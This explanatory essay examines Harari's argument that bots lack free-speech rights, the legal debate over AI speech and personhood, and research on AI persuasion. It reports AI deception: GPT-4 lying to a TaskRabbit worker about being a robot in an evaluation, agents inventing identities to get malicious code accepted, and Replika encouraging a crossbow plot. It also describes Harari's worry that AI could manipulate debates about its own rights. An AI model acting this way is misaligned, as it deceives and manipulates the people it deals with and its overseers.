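# Yuval Noah Harari's argument that free speech belongs to humans and not to bots

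## What Harari said and the view of democracy behind it

Yuval Noah Harari is an Israeli historian whose books have sold more than 50 million copies. The best known is *Sapiens* (2011). Since 2023 he has argued that people have a right to free speech and software does not. *What Happens When the Bots Compete for Your Love?* (Harari, 2024) is his best-known statement of this view. In this New York Times essay, published on 4 September and adapted from his book *Nexus*, he wrote that freedom of speech "is a human right that should be reserved for humans ..." He concludes from this that AI systems should be allowed to talk with people only if they identify themselves as AI, and that companies should be liable for what their algorithms promote, though not for what their users write.

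In this debate, a bot is a software account or program that posts or converses, whether or not people know it is software. Harari uses "fake human" or "counterfeit human" for a bot that pretends to be a person.

Harari's famous words are the second half of a sentence that begins, "If tech giants and libertarians complain that such measures violate freedom of speech." The second half says someone should remind them whose right it is. "Such measures" means a ban on counterfeit humans. Just before this, Harari wrote that AIs "are welcome to join many conversations," for instance in the classroom and the clinic, "provided they identify themselves as A.I.s." *Yuval Noah Harari asks* (Picciano, 2024) reprinted the text in full.

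Harari's statement that bots have no freedom of speech answers one objection to his rule against bots posing as humans. The rule still allows honest chatbots to talk, though the statement could easily be read on its own as a case for silencing machines altogether. But his reason is wider than the rule. If bots have no freedom of speech, honest bots lack it too, and a government that wanted to ban them along with the impostors could cite his statement. He welcomes AI doctors because they are useful to people, and he does not claim that they have a right to speak.

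In the United States, the complaint Harari expects from tech giants and libertarians would rest on the First Amendment, the part of the Constitution that bars government from abridging freedom of speech. It doesn't restrain private companies, so a platform may delete bots whenever it likes, but a law ordering it to do so has to pass a constitutional test. Harari's essay never mentions the First Amendment. He speaks of a human right, which is primarily a moral claim, and American courts may or may not follow it.

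### The versions of the sentence

Harari was making the point well before the essay. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio and Yuval Noah Harari discuss AI, democracy and the future* (2023), an event report from the Montréal AI institute, has him telling a business conference on 24 May 2023: "Bots don't have free speech or rights, humans do." The audience applauded. Two months later, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yuval Noah Harari*, the line is "Bots don't have freedom of expression," and he adds that a ban on them has "no cost in terms of freedom of expression." (That same July, as Mollman (2023), in *Tech execs should face ‘20 years in jail’ for letting A.I. bots*, reported, he also wanted prison terms for executives who let bots pass as people.)

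Fridman pressed him on whether people might come to love such systems, and whether it would then be right to remove their voice from social media. "I'm not saying they shouldn't have a voice," Harari replied. "You can have your voice as an AI." The welcome in the Times essay was therefore not a late concession, because he had already held both parts of his position for more than a year.

*Nexus*, published six days after the essay, makes the argument more bluntly. In the passage that Goodreads reproduces, Harari writes that "bots don't have freedom of speech." He says democracies should be very careful about banning human beings from a public platform, but a ban on bots "doesn't violate anyone's rights, because bots don't have rights." He credits the philosopher Daniel Dennett with the proposal to outlaw fake humans as firmly as fake money. Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*,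 in turn describes Dennett's own essay on the subject as amplifying worries that Harari had already aired in The Economist.

These are all Harari's own words, from print, a transcript or a reporter's quotation, but they are not quite consistent. In Montréal, on the podcast and in *Nexus*, he states as fact that bots do not have this right. In the Times he says the right "should be" reserved for humans, which leaves open that lawmakers or judges could one day decide otherwise. That possibility has come to worry him more. By August 2026, according to the OECD's *Yuval Noah Harari Warns of AI Manipulation in Rights and Policy Debates* (2026), he was warning that AI systems could sway public debate about their own rights.

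In the Times essay, Harari complains at length about algorithms but proposes only one of the two policies, the ban on bots that pretend to be human. He proposed both in a 2024 interview with the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin, transcribed as The Singju Post's *We Can Split The Atom But Not Distinguish Truth*. When Sorkin asked how he would regulate if he were king for a day, Harari said he would "make social media corporations liable for the actions of their algorithms," but not for the actions of users, and would have a rule that AIs "cannot pretend to be human beings." He proposed both policies again in a 2025 interview with the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. He told the British podcast The News Agents that he tended to agree with Facebook and Twitter "that it is not their job to censor their human users."

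### The premises

"Democracy is a conversation," the Times essay begins. Harari contrasted democracy with dictatorship in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview Gardels conducted for the magazine Noema. A dictatorship sends all information to one centre, which makes all the decisions. In a democracy, many companies, associations and individuals decide things for themselves, and voters, courts and a free press can correct the centre when it errs. This depends on people being able to change one another's minds. Harari writes in the essay that someone who argues about abortion with a disguised propaganda bot therefore loses twice, because the bot can't be persuaded and everything the person reveals helps it sharpen its case.

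A paid human propagandist is just as closed to persuasion and can take notes just as well. Harari thinks the new factor is the number of bots. He told Fridman about millions, potentially billions, of AI agents that never sleep and that tailor their words to each listener's life story. He said a public sphere full of them would ruin trust between people, and democracy along with it.

Harari next argues from history that before the newspaper, the telegraph and the radio, no technology let millions of people hold a conversation, so democracy existed only in tribes and in city-states such as Athens and Rome. Because large democracies depend on information technology, he argues, a big change in that technology destabilizes them. *The Fantastical Scenarios of Yuval Noah Harari*, a review in the libertarian magazine Reason, disputes his account of Rome. The reviewer accuses him of passing over inconvenient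 details, and argues that Caesar's ability to spread information from abroad eased his rise to dictatorship. The reviewer adds that Harari at times retreats to a milder claim, that Rome's means of communication could not have supported a mass democracy across the whole empire, and concedes that this may be true. The dispute does little to weaken the case for the two policies, which needs only the much weaker claim, true whatever happened in Rome, that citizens now do much of their arguing through channels that bots can enter.

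The third premise is that information is not truth. In *Nexus*, Harari rejects what he calls the naive view of information, which holds that gathering enough information leads to truth and then to wisdom, so the cure for bad information is more information. He attributes this view to Ronald Reagan, who in 1989 called information "the oxygen of the modern age," and to Barack Obama, who told an audience in Shanghai in 2009 that a society grows stronger as information flows more freely. Both men were talking about openness against state control, which is a narrower and more defensible idea than the naive view. But at least one influential person has held the naive view. In his endorsement of the paperback, Bill Gates counts himself among those who saw more information as always good, and says of Harari that "he's right and I was wrong."

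Harari's case against it is mostly that telling the truth takes more time and effort than making something up. He told Gardels that a scholar may spend ten years learning Latin, Greek and how to read inscriptions before writing a truthful account of the Roman Empire, but a writer of fiction can put down the first thing that comes to mind. Truth is also complicated and often painful to hear, while fiction can be as simple and pleasing as its author wants. He concludes that fiction will win an open contest with truth unless universities, newspapers and courts do the laborious work of finding the truth and promoting it.

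Harari nonetheless opposes censorship. Free speech "includes the freedom to tell lies," he told Sorkin, and he wants no "truth police" to decide what people may say. The distinction between humans and bots matters so much to him because, having ruled out controls on what people say, he needs something else to regulate.

Harari's last premise, which he repeats often, is that AI is an agent and not a tool. A printing press cannot choose what to print and an atom bomb cannot choose which city to destroy, but an AI can make decisions and come up with new ideas. He gave Sorkin the example of a coffee machine. A machine that makes espresso at the press of a button is merely automated, but one that has watched a customer for weeks, predicts the order and invents a new drink is an AI.

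Harari counts recommendation algorithms as AIs of this kind, though primitive ones. These algorithms decide which posts a social network's users see and in what order. Companies have built many of them to increase engagement, which means clicks, replies and viewing time. Harari says the algorithms experimented on millions of users, discovered that hate, fear and greed keep people at the screen, and began to promote posts that stir those feelings, though nobody at the companies had asked for hatred. Showing a post to more people than would otherwise have seen it is called amplification.

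In *Is now the most exciting point in human history?*, a review in The Spectator, Ball (2024) thinks this excuses the managers. He writes that Facebook would not change its recommendation engine or hire enough moderators in places such as Myanmar, and that those "are human decisions." He is right, but his point weakens Harari's premise more than Harari's policy. If executives chose to keep an engine they could have changed, the case for making their company pay is simpler. Harari partly agrees. He told Sorkin that when a company's algorithms spread hate because that is its business model, "it's on you." But Ball's correction does threaten the clean division between human speech and machine action. The more human the choice behind a news feed, the more it resembles an exercise of free speech, which Harari wants to leave alone.

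Harari's two policies follow fairly directly from these premises. People may say what they like, including lies. Software sometimes takes part in their conversation without being identified as software, and sometimes selects, out of sight, which people get heard. His remedy for the first problem is a disclosure rule, meaning a legal duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. For the second, it is liability. Harari believes that neither policy restricts what any person can say, but he does not believe that the two are enough. He told Sorkin that no rigid set of rules will keep up with AI, and that the greater need is for "living institutions," with their own talent and technology, that can spot problems as they develop.

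### How readers received it

*Nexus* sold well and divided its reviewers, often over the same passages. A starred review in Kirkus Reviews called Harari's claim that most information is not an attempt to represent reality, but instead ties things together, an "intriguing declaration". Ball thought the idea was empty, objecting that if information is whatever connects things, then a piece of string between two glasses is information.

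Dennis Duncan's review in the New York Times, which Picciano reprinted in *New Book*, was mixed. Duncan found Harari's account of how democracies and dictatorships handle information "too vague" to make a useful theory. He preferred the second half of the book, which he described as an extended policy brief on AI, and called it a "useful, well-informed primer" that is "wise and bold" in places. One can consistently accept both judgments, because a duty on bots to identify themselves does not depend on any general theory of what information is.

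The historian Daniel Immerwahr was harsher in The Atlantic. *Yuval Noah Harari's Apocalyptic Vision* (Immerwahr, 2024) called Harari "Silicon Valley's ideal of what a chatbot should be," a writer who raids libraries and reduces history to bullet points. The Week's digest of the reviews quoted Immerwahr's remark about Harari's "taste for provocative simplifications." The line about humans and bots is a fair example of such a simplification, at least when it is quoted without the rest of its paragraph.

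A more practical doubt is whether persuasion by machine is a new danger at all. A reader signing as MarkW raised it in May 2023, in the comments on Econlib's *Harari and the Danger of Artificial Intelligence*, Pierre Lemieux's reply to Harari's Economist essay of that April. MarkW wrote that millions of people already produce political content every day for free, and that "attention is scarce, not text." Lemieux did take the danger seriously, but he objected to Harari's proposed remedy, an AI regulator modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration, because he feared AI in the hands of the state more than AI in many private hands.

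Lemieux replied that if a hundred million bots argued online for the same conspiracy theory, people would keep running into it, and that people tend to believe what comes easily to mind. MarkW asked where all that output would find readers. Another commenter, Dylan, then offered the better example of the "wrong number" text scam, in which a swindler may chat with a stranger for weeks or months before asking for money. The scam takes a lot of human labor, and a chatbot could run it on far more victims at once. MarkW was not persuaded. He said he does not answer unknown numbers and asked how a bot would ever get his attention.

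Harari's 2024 essay reads almost like a response, although he does not mention the exchange. He writes that the battle lines "are now shifting from attention to intimacy." A bot that can win one person's trust does not need a crowd's attention, and he tells several stories of people whom chatbots moved or fooled. The stories show that some people will listen to a machine, which is part of what MarkW doubted. They do not show whether an anonymous bot in an argument about climate change persuades strangers any better than an anonymous human does, and neither man offered evidence on that question.

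## Whether a bot can hold a right to free speech

Suppose an American state forbids chatbots to discuss abortion and enforces the law against one that tells every user it is an AI. Harari's rule against bots that pose as humans would not apply, but the state's lawyers could still quote him to argue that silencing software takes away nobody's rights.

Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, use a similar law to show why that conclusion does not follow. They agree with Harari that AI programs have no constitutional rights. But the company that made the bot, the person who uses it to write something, and the person who wants to read its answers might also complain.

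### The bot

*Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (Brown, 2026) surveys the arguments against a bot having its own right to free speech, several of which depend on consciousness. The philosopher Christian List accepts that an AI system could be an agent if it had some internal picture of the world, something that works as a goal, and the ability to act on its surroundings on the basis of both. But he thinks that a being can hold rights for its own sake only if it is conscious, and that current computers are not.

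Harari still insists that AI is an agent and not a tool, as he told Jiménez Barca (2026) in the El País interview *Yuval Noah Harari*. If AI is an agent, one could fairly ask why it should not speak on its own behalf. List's distinction lets Harari answer that making decisions is not enough, because something must also matter to the one who makes them.

The law professor Tim Wu's argument would suit Harari less well. Wu wrote in 2013 that speaking machines, such as search engines, are tools that help people communicate, and that they cannot identify with the information they handle. His argument leads to Harari's conclusion, but it relies on the premise Harari most firmly rejects, that these machines are tools.

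Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn go further and deny that chatbots make assertions at all. In their view, a speaker can assert something only if others can sanction that speaker. A person caught lying loses credibility and is worse off for it. A broken thermometer is no worse off when people stop trusting it, and Butlin and Viebahn think the same is true of a chatbot, even one that adjusts to negative feedback.

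On the other side, the legal scholars Toni Massaro and Helen Norton argued in 2016 that AI systems may become so clever, and so disconnected from any human director, that their speech is "theirs, not ours." Another scholar, Garvey, argues that Wu overestimates how much people reflect before they speak. Much of what they say comes from unconscious emotion, Garvey says, and the First Amendment protects it anyway. Garvey concludes that some types of AI are eligible for protection too.

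Brown replies that a man who shouts in anger could still have stopped to think. The man has the capacity to endorse or reject his own words, even if he doesn't use it, and Brown doubts that AI systems have that capacity. This seems right about the man but less conclusive about AI systems, because chatbots revise drafts and withdraw claims when a user challenges them, and the dispute is over whether that counts as endorsing anything.

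The premise about consciousness is also less certain than it looks. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel holds that nobody knows whether AI systems are conscious or is likely to find out soon. Some people would therefore grant AI rights as a precaution. But a right not to suffer would not imply a right to speak. For that, a bot would need some interest in being heard, and there is little reason to think that today's chatbots have one. On present evidence, Harari is probably right that the bot has no right to free speech, and the abortion law does not wrong it.

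The law professor Frank Pasquale drew the same line before Harari did. In a February 2018 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Preventing a Posthuman Law of Freedom of Expression*, he argued that free speech belongs first of all to people, and to software "only secondarily (if at all)." He took the slogan "free speech for people" from a campaign group that opposes *Citizens United*, the 2010 Supreme Court decision on corporations' political speech. Pasquale was as worried about companies as about machines, and he expected social media firms to fight regulation by claiming that their algorithmic feeds were speech. He wanted courts to protect only speech with "some recognizable relation to human cognition."

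### The maker and the writer

Companies are not conscious, but American law gives them a right to free speech. This right is derivative, meaning that the law gives it to an entity to protect the interests of others. A chatbot's lack of consciousness therefore cannot settle the case of the abortion law, because the chatbot's maker can go to court in its own name.

Volokh and colleagues compare an AI company to a newspaper publisher, which hires reporters and sets up procedures. The company chooses what to train its model on and which answers to reward, and those choices shape what the chatbot tells people about abortion. This argument is easier to make after the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Moody v. NetChoice*, which treated a platform's content moderation as expression.

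But nobody at the company has written most of the chatbot's answers, or even seen them. The law professor Lawrence Lessig argues that a text is not the speech of whoever built the algorithm if no individual programmed its substance in advance. Dan Burk, another law professor, likens AI output to patterns in clouds, in which people find meanings that no one put there. Volokh and colleagues think this goes too far, since chatbots, unlike clouds, are designed by companies to produce text that people will understand. They also see a weakness in their own comparison. Companies make many decisions that affect what they later say, including whom to fire, and the First Amendment can't protect every one.

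Leaving the question open seems wise. A company would have a good free speech claim against the state if it had deliberately trained its chatbot to defend or oppose abortion rights, and a weaker one if the chatbot merely happened to produce a paragraph on the subject. A court would struggle to draw a line between the two cases.

A person who writes with a chatbot has a stronger claim to free speech protection. Someone drafting a letter to a legislator about abortion might ask the bot for background and a first draft, then rewrite the draft. Volokh and colleagues compare the bot to a video camera. A person holding a camera isn't saying anything, but several federal appeals courts have recognized a right to film police officers in public because the recording becomes material for later speech.

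The philosopher Sarah Fisher objects that a person who types a prompt leaves many small decisions to the model, and so is not the sole author of the resulting text. She concludes that such text lacks the expressive value of human writing and does not qualify for the same protection. That may be true of a page that someone generates and pastes without thought, but it is much less persuasive for a letter that its sender has rewritten and signed.

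If the state forbade a pamphleteer to print anything about abortion, few people would think the ban trivial just because the pamphleteer could still write by hand. The same objection applies if the state argues that the letter-writer can still write without help.

### The listener

Volokh and colleagues put most weight on the fourth party, the listeners. People have a right to receive speech, and that right can protect speech whose source has no rights of its own. The main precedent is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). Congress had told the Post Office to hold mail from abroad that it judged to be communist political propaganda, and deliver it only if the addressee sent in a card asking for it. Corliss Lamont, an American who published pamphlets, sued after the Post Office held his copy of the *Peking Review*.

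The Supreme Court struck the law down because it burdened the addressee's rights. Justice William Brennan added that it was unclear whether the First Amendment protected a foreign government's propaganda, but he thought the law unconstitutional anyway because Americans had a right to receive it. Volokh and colleagues want courts to treat a chatbot like the *Peking Review*, as a source whose readers have rights even though it may have none itself. They make the same point with dead authors. Courts have held that the dead have no constitutional rights, yet readers clearly have a protected interest in reading Aristotle, Galileo and Machiavelli.

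Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, reaches a similar view through *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972). The government had refused to let Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist, into the United States to speak at a university colloquium. Mandel had no constitutional right to enter, but the professors who wanted to hear him argued that the refusal violated their own rights. The Court agreed that the First Amendment was at stake. Sunstein infers from the case that whenever people want to hear something, the government must justify restricting it, even if the speaker has no rights.

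The professors lost, however. The Court deferred to the government's power over immigration and held that it had given a legitimate reason for keeping Mandel out. *Mandel* therefore supports only a modest form of Sunstein's rule, in which the government must give listeners a justification, but a minimal one is sometimes enough. *Lamont* is the better precedent for chatbots, because a chatbot's answer is more like a magazine sent by post than a visitor at the border.

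Lessig offers *Bluman v. FEC* as a counterexample. In that 2011 case, a federal court upheld a ban on campaign contributions and spending by certain noncitizens, and the Supreme Court affirmed the decision. The ban stood even though American voters might have wanted to hear what those noncitizens had to say. Lessig concludes that having listeners does not make all political speech protected. Volokh and colleagues answer that *Bluman* falls under special rules about foreigners taking part in elections and similar processes, and that it does not affect *Lamont*. Their argument seems stronger. But elections are also where Harari has some of his best reasons to fear bots, and the listeners' right may be weakest there.

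Karl Mannheim and Jeffery Atik make a more basic reply, arguing that the right to hear extends only to "human generated communications." Volokh and colleagues respond that the right rests on a communication's value to the person receiving it, and that a text can be worth reading whoever or whatever composed it. This is a good argument about what the right is for, but their precedents do not quite prove it. People produced and meant something by the works of Aristotle, the *Peking Review*, and the advertisements, prison letters and foreign propaganda in these cases.

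Of the complaints against the abortion law, the listener's is still the easiest to understand. A woman who asks the chatbot what her state's law allows gets no answer, and neither does a voter who wants the best arguments on each side before a referendum. Both know they are talking to software and want to read what it produces. Harari's statement that bots have no rights doesn't address their complaint, because they are claiming their own right as humans.

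The listener's interest can also justify regulation. Brown draws on the philosopher Marciel, who argues that citizens have a right to information because democracy goes badly when they are ignorant. That right can be read as requiring governments to leave information providers alone, or as allowing them to intervene. Brown suggests that the second reading could support rules against chatbots that spread misinformation, or rules that make chatbots answer questions on controversial topics. Neither reading supports the abortion law. A disclosure rule is much easier to justify because it gives listeners a fact without removing any speech, and Volokh and colleagues allow that some rules of that kind may be constitutional.

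European law also protects the listener. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights covers the freedom to "receive and impart information and ideas," and the legal scholar Marco Bassini sees no apparent reason to exclude AI-generated content. In *Autronic AG v. Switzerland* (1990), the European Court of Human Rights held that Article 10 applies to companies as well as people, and ruled for a Swiss electronics company that wanted to receive Soviet television by satellite. Harari's phrase "a human right that should be reserved for humans" therefore poorly describes Europe's main human-rights treaty, though the treaty does let governments restrict expression through laws that are necessary in a democratic society.

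### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

An American judge considered these arguments in a lawsuit over the death of a 14-year-old boy. Sewell Setzer III, of Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind the app, its founders and Google. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the First Amendment protected what the chatbot had written to her son. It relied heavily on its users' right to receive that speech.

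In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go forward. She accepted that the company could raise its users' First Amendment rights, a partial win for the listener argument. But she wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She thought the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech.

Conway declined to decide whether AI output is protected speech, early in the lawsuit and before the parties had established the facts. Garcia's suit also concerned the harm that a product had allegedly done to a child, not a law against a topic, and a court could allow such a suit while striking down the abortion law. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, which ended the case before an appeal could resolve the question.

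Conway's hesitation shows a weakness in the listener argument. Listeners have a right to receive speech, but if a string of words with no speaker behind it is not speech, that right does not cover it, and Mannheim and Atik are correct. Mei (2026), in *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, argues instead that the Supreme Court's precedents protect AI-generated content despite the harm it does. Mei does not welcome this, and warns that courts are turning the First Amendment into a "generalized veto on governance itself." Mei's prediction looks sound for a law as crude as the abortion ban, which would keep willing adults from reading about a political question, but it is less certain for a grieving parent's claim for damages.

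### From speech to legal personhood

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Harari widened his claim from speech to AI rights in general. According to Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, he compared AIs to millions of immigrants who would take jobs, change cultures and perhaps be loyal to foreign companies or governments. He asked the leaders there whether their countries would recognize AIs as legal persons. *Yuval Harari called for a global ban on AI legal personhood*, a response by a specialist in the law of persons, summed up Harari's answer as "Just don't" and asked what the alternative was.

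Four months later Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed a legal category for "non-human corporations" run by AI agents. Harari replied in the Financial Times on 8 June. La Nación's *Yuval Harari cuestionó a Milei por su iniciativa* (2026) reproduces his article at length in Spanish. He wrote that such companies could presumably own assets, hire people, sue and even donate to political campaigns. According to the Buenos Aires Times (2026), he called legal personhood "a master key" to a country's financial, economic and political systems.

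The mention of campaign donations connects this to his earlier argument. American law already gives corporations a derivative right to political speech, so an AI that controlled one could use that right without any court deciding that bots have free speech.

Harari's main objection is that an AI could not be punished as a human can. A human chief executive fears bankruptcy but fears ten years in prison more. An AI chief executive could not go to prison, and it might do anything to avoid bankruptcy, because bankruptcy would end it. Milei had held up the Dutch East India Company as the pioneer of limited liability, which he said made Amsterdam rich. Harari answered that in 1619 the same company burned Jayakarta, in what is now Indonesia, and built Batavia there as the seat of an empire it ran for its shareholders.

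The Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over ‘non-human companies’ as Argentina pushes AI legal framework* reports Milei's reply that nobody can jail an ordinary corporation either. States fine corporations, seize their assets and dissolve them, and an AI that valued its own survival would have reason to fear the same. He argued that autonomous businesses may appear whether or not the law recognizes them, and that recognition would give the authorities clear powers over them. He also pointed out that Harari had praised limited liability in *Sapiens* as one of humanity's most ingenious inventions.

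Milei and Harari both guess that an AI would care about being liquidated. Milei expects the threat to make it behave, while Harari expects it to become desperate, and no country has yet tested this. Argentina's bill is less radical than either man suggests. *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in July that the bill requires a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability. Harari had written that AI-run companies could operate without any human's involvement or liability.

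Milei was defending a convenience for business and did not claim that AI is owed anything. Samir Chopra and Laurence White come closer to that claim. *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay that opposes AI personhood, quotes them as calling it "chauvinistic" at best to deny legal personhood to the autonomous agents they foresee. According to the essay, Lawrence Solum, who wrote an early article on the subject in 1992, felt that refusing AI rights because it is not human sounded uncomfortably like a slave owner's reasoning, though he eventually rejected the comparison.

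Harari's latest remarks are a kind of answer to this appeal. He made them in August 2026 on Insider, a podcast from The Economist, and *《人类简史》作者赫拉利：现在就应抵制赋予AI权利* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported them. He said that animals cannot take part in debates about their welfare, but an AI will know that people are debating its rights, and it will lead and manipulate the debate. He thought AI companions would be especially persuasive because they spend hours a day learning what moves a particular person. He therefore argued that people should resist giving AI rights now, before such systems are too embedded in society to refuse.

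This is a good reason to distrust what a chatbot says about itself. Companies train chatbots on human writing, so a chatbot's moving plea for freedom would be weak evidence that it wants to be free. But that is no reason to think that AI has no interests. A future system that did have interests would presumably argue for them as well as it could, and Harari's advice would be to refuse it as he would refuse a fraud. The same report mentions that Britain's AI Security Institute had found AI agents inventing false identities to talk software developers into accepting malicious code. The agents did this to complete cybersecurity tasks that people had set them. Their behavior shows skill at deception, but it is not evidence for or against the idea that an AI could deserve rights.

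A worldwide ban on AI personhood would not save the abortion law, because the claim of the woman who wanted to know what her state allows does not depend on the chatbot being a person.

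## The proposed ban on bots that pose as people

Harari's first policy would forbid people to pass software off as a human being, and it does not depend on whether a bot could ever have rights. He explained it most fully in July 2023 at AI for Good, a United Nations summit in Geneva. Mollman reported that he wanted a law under which "you're not allowed to pass them in public as real people," not a law against making bots. An AI doctor would be legal as long as patients knew it was not human.

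He modeled the penalty on the law against counterfeit money. Governments have strict rules against forgery because trade suffers when nobody trusts the currency, and he thinks trust between people needs the same protection. He proposed 20 years in prison for anyone who creates fake people, and the same for anyone who allows them on a platform "without taking effective countermeasures." He said this would quickly lead the tech giants to find ways to keep fake people out. The Times essay keeps the ban but does not mention prison.

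The analogy between bots and counterfeit money works in at least one respect. Forged notes do much of their harm through their number, and bots can too. A thousand fake citizens can make a fringe opinion look popular even if none of them persuades anyone. But Harari would jail an executive whose defenses against other people's bots were too weak, while a shopkeeper who accepts a forged note by mistake does not go to prison.

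In the Times essay, Harari gives two reasons for not arguing with a hidden bot: it cannot be persuaded, and it learns how to persuade. Both apply equally to a propaganda bot that admits to being software. But a citizen would then know what she was talking to, and could end the conversation or keep things to herself.

### The essay's three stories

Only one of the three main stories in the essay involves a bot that pretended to be human. While developing GPT-4, OpenAI worked with the Alignment Research Center to test what the model could do. In Harari's telling, GPT-4 had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. It asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve the puzzle. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 denied it and claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker helped.

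The evaluators' transcript, ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example*, shows that people did more of the work than this suggests. In their prompt, the evaluators instructed the model to hire a human to open an account for it at 2Captcha, a paid service that solves CAPTCHAs. They also gave it a TaskRabbit login, a debit card and a fake name, Mary Brown. A researcher carried out the model's clicks and keystrokes and described the resulting pages to it in text. When the model met a CAPTCHA while logging in to the new account, it planned to hand the puzzle to another copy of itself. The researcher replaced that step with a hint that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs.

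But the model generated the lie itself. The transcript shows no instruction to deny being a robot or to invent a disability. The worker, who had solved one puzzle before asking the question, then solved another, but the CAPTCHA timed out before the model could submit the answer, and the researcher ended the test. Harari leaves out this failure. The story is weak evidence that GPT-4 could get past a website's defenses by itself, but it is a good example of what his rule is meant to prevent, because a worker asked directly whether the customer was a robot and got a false answer. The evaluators, who had given the model a human name to use, would be partly to blame.

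Blake Lemoine, by contrast, knew that he was talking to a bot. Lemoine, an engineer at Google, was testing the company's chatbot LaMDA for hate speech when he came to believe that it was conscious. He told The Washington Post that he would have taken it for a child of seven or eight "if I didn't know exactly what it was." After he went public, Google put him on leave for breaching its confidentiality policies, according to BigDATAwire's *Google Suspends Senior Engineer After He Claims LaMDA is Sentient* (2022). Google fired him in July 2022 and called his claims "wholly unfounded," according to Cabral's *Google fires software engineer Blake Lemoine* (2022). Harari thinks Lemoine was probably wrong, and is more struck that he risked his job for a chatbot.

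On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Harari reports that Sarai, Chail's chatbot companion on the app Replika, had called his plan "very wise." Harari concedes that the idea was Chail's own and that Chail apparently already had mental difficulties. The judge's findings in *R v Chail* support this, since Chail had thought of killing the Queen earlier in 2021 and bought the crossbow on 9 November, more than three weeks before he joined Replika (Hilliard, 2023).

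Sarai did encourage him. On 22 December it reassured him that he could go after his target earlier than planned. But it had also told him that his purpose was to live, which Harari does not mention. Chail told the police that he gave himself up because he remembered those words, and the judge accepted this. Sarai had not posed as a human. When Chail brought up its programming a week before the break-in, it answered that it was an AI, "a robot through and through." He later believed he was communicating with an angel through the app.

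Harari uses these two stories to show the power of fake intimacy, and to some extent they do. But his rule would have helped neither man, because it permits intimacy with a chatbot that is identified as one. If intimacy is the danger, the law also has to cover these chatbots, for instance by regulating how a companion app responds to a user who talks of killing someone.

### How well AI persuades

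There is now better evidence than these stories that chatbots can change people's political opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. The researchers told 19 AI models to argue for a position on one of 707 political issues, in conversations of about nine minutes. On average, the conversation moved people's opinions by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. Among people who had talked with GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained a month later.

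The same experiments give Harari's second reason only modest support. In some versions, the model knew the person's starting opinion and their reasons for it, and in others it also knew facts such as their age and party. This personalization increased persuasion by less than half a point on average. Models were most persuasive when they packed the conversation with factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Still, a nine-minute conversation is a poor test of what a bot could do after someone has confided in it for months. Even a model that starts out knowing nothing about someone can respond to what they say, which may be part of why a conversation with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than a fixed message it had written.

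*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on political acts rather than survey opinions. AI models asked people to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, with their names and email addresses. Across two experiments with 14,779 British adults, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. The researchers paid participants, and they warn that it may be hard to get as much attention from unpaid people.

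Harari and his early critics left open whether an anonymous bot persuades strangers better than an anonymous human does. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) comes much closer to settling the question. In four experiments, a website matched people live with either an AI or a human persuader, without telling them which, and the AI was more persuasive than the human experts. Harari's worry about hidden bots therefore applies to more than their numbers, because a single bot may be more persuasive than a skilled propagandist.

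Undisclosed bots have also passed as people outside the laboratory. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran 34 undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum for arguments. According to *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), the accounts posted more than 1,500 comments, took on invented identities, and tailored replies to each user's gender, age, ethnicity and politics, which they guessed from old posts. The researchers told the moderators only after the experiment ended. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level." The researchers' draft paper has since been taken down, so the episode is better evidence that bots can pass as people in an ordinary forum than of how many minds they change there. It also partly resolves the doubt about attention, since nobody paid the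 forum's users to reply.

### What a label changes

Experiments mostly suggest that a bot keeps most of its power to persuade when people know what it is. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favor of one of four policies, such as paying college athletes. They told some people that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. The messages moved opinion by almost 10 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference.

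The comparison between the AI label and the false human label is the most relevant to Harari, because people shown the false label believed the sort of lie he wants to ban. Messages with the false label did about one point better, which could easily be chance, and the data make a gain of more than about three points unlikely. But these were single, factual messages on subjects few people feel strongly about. Gallegos and colleagues expect that a label might matter more if the AI wrote in a more personal, human-sounding way, as a bot posing as a friend presumably would.

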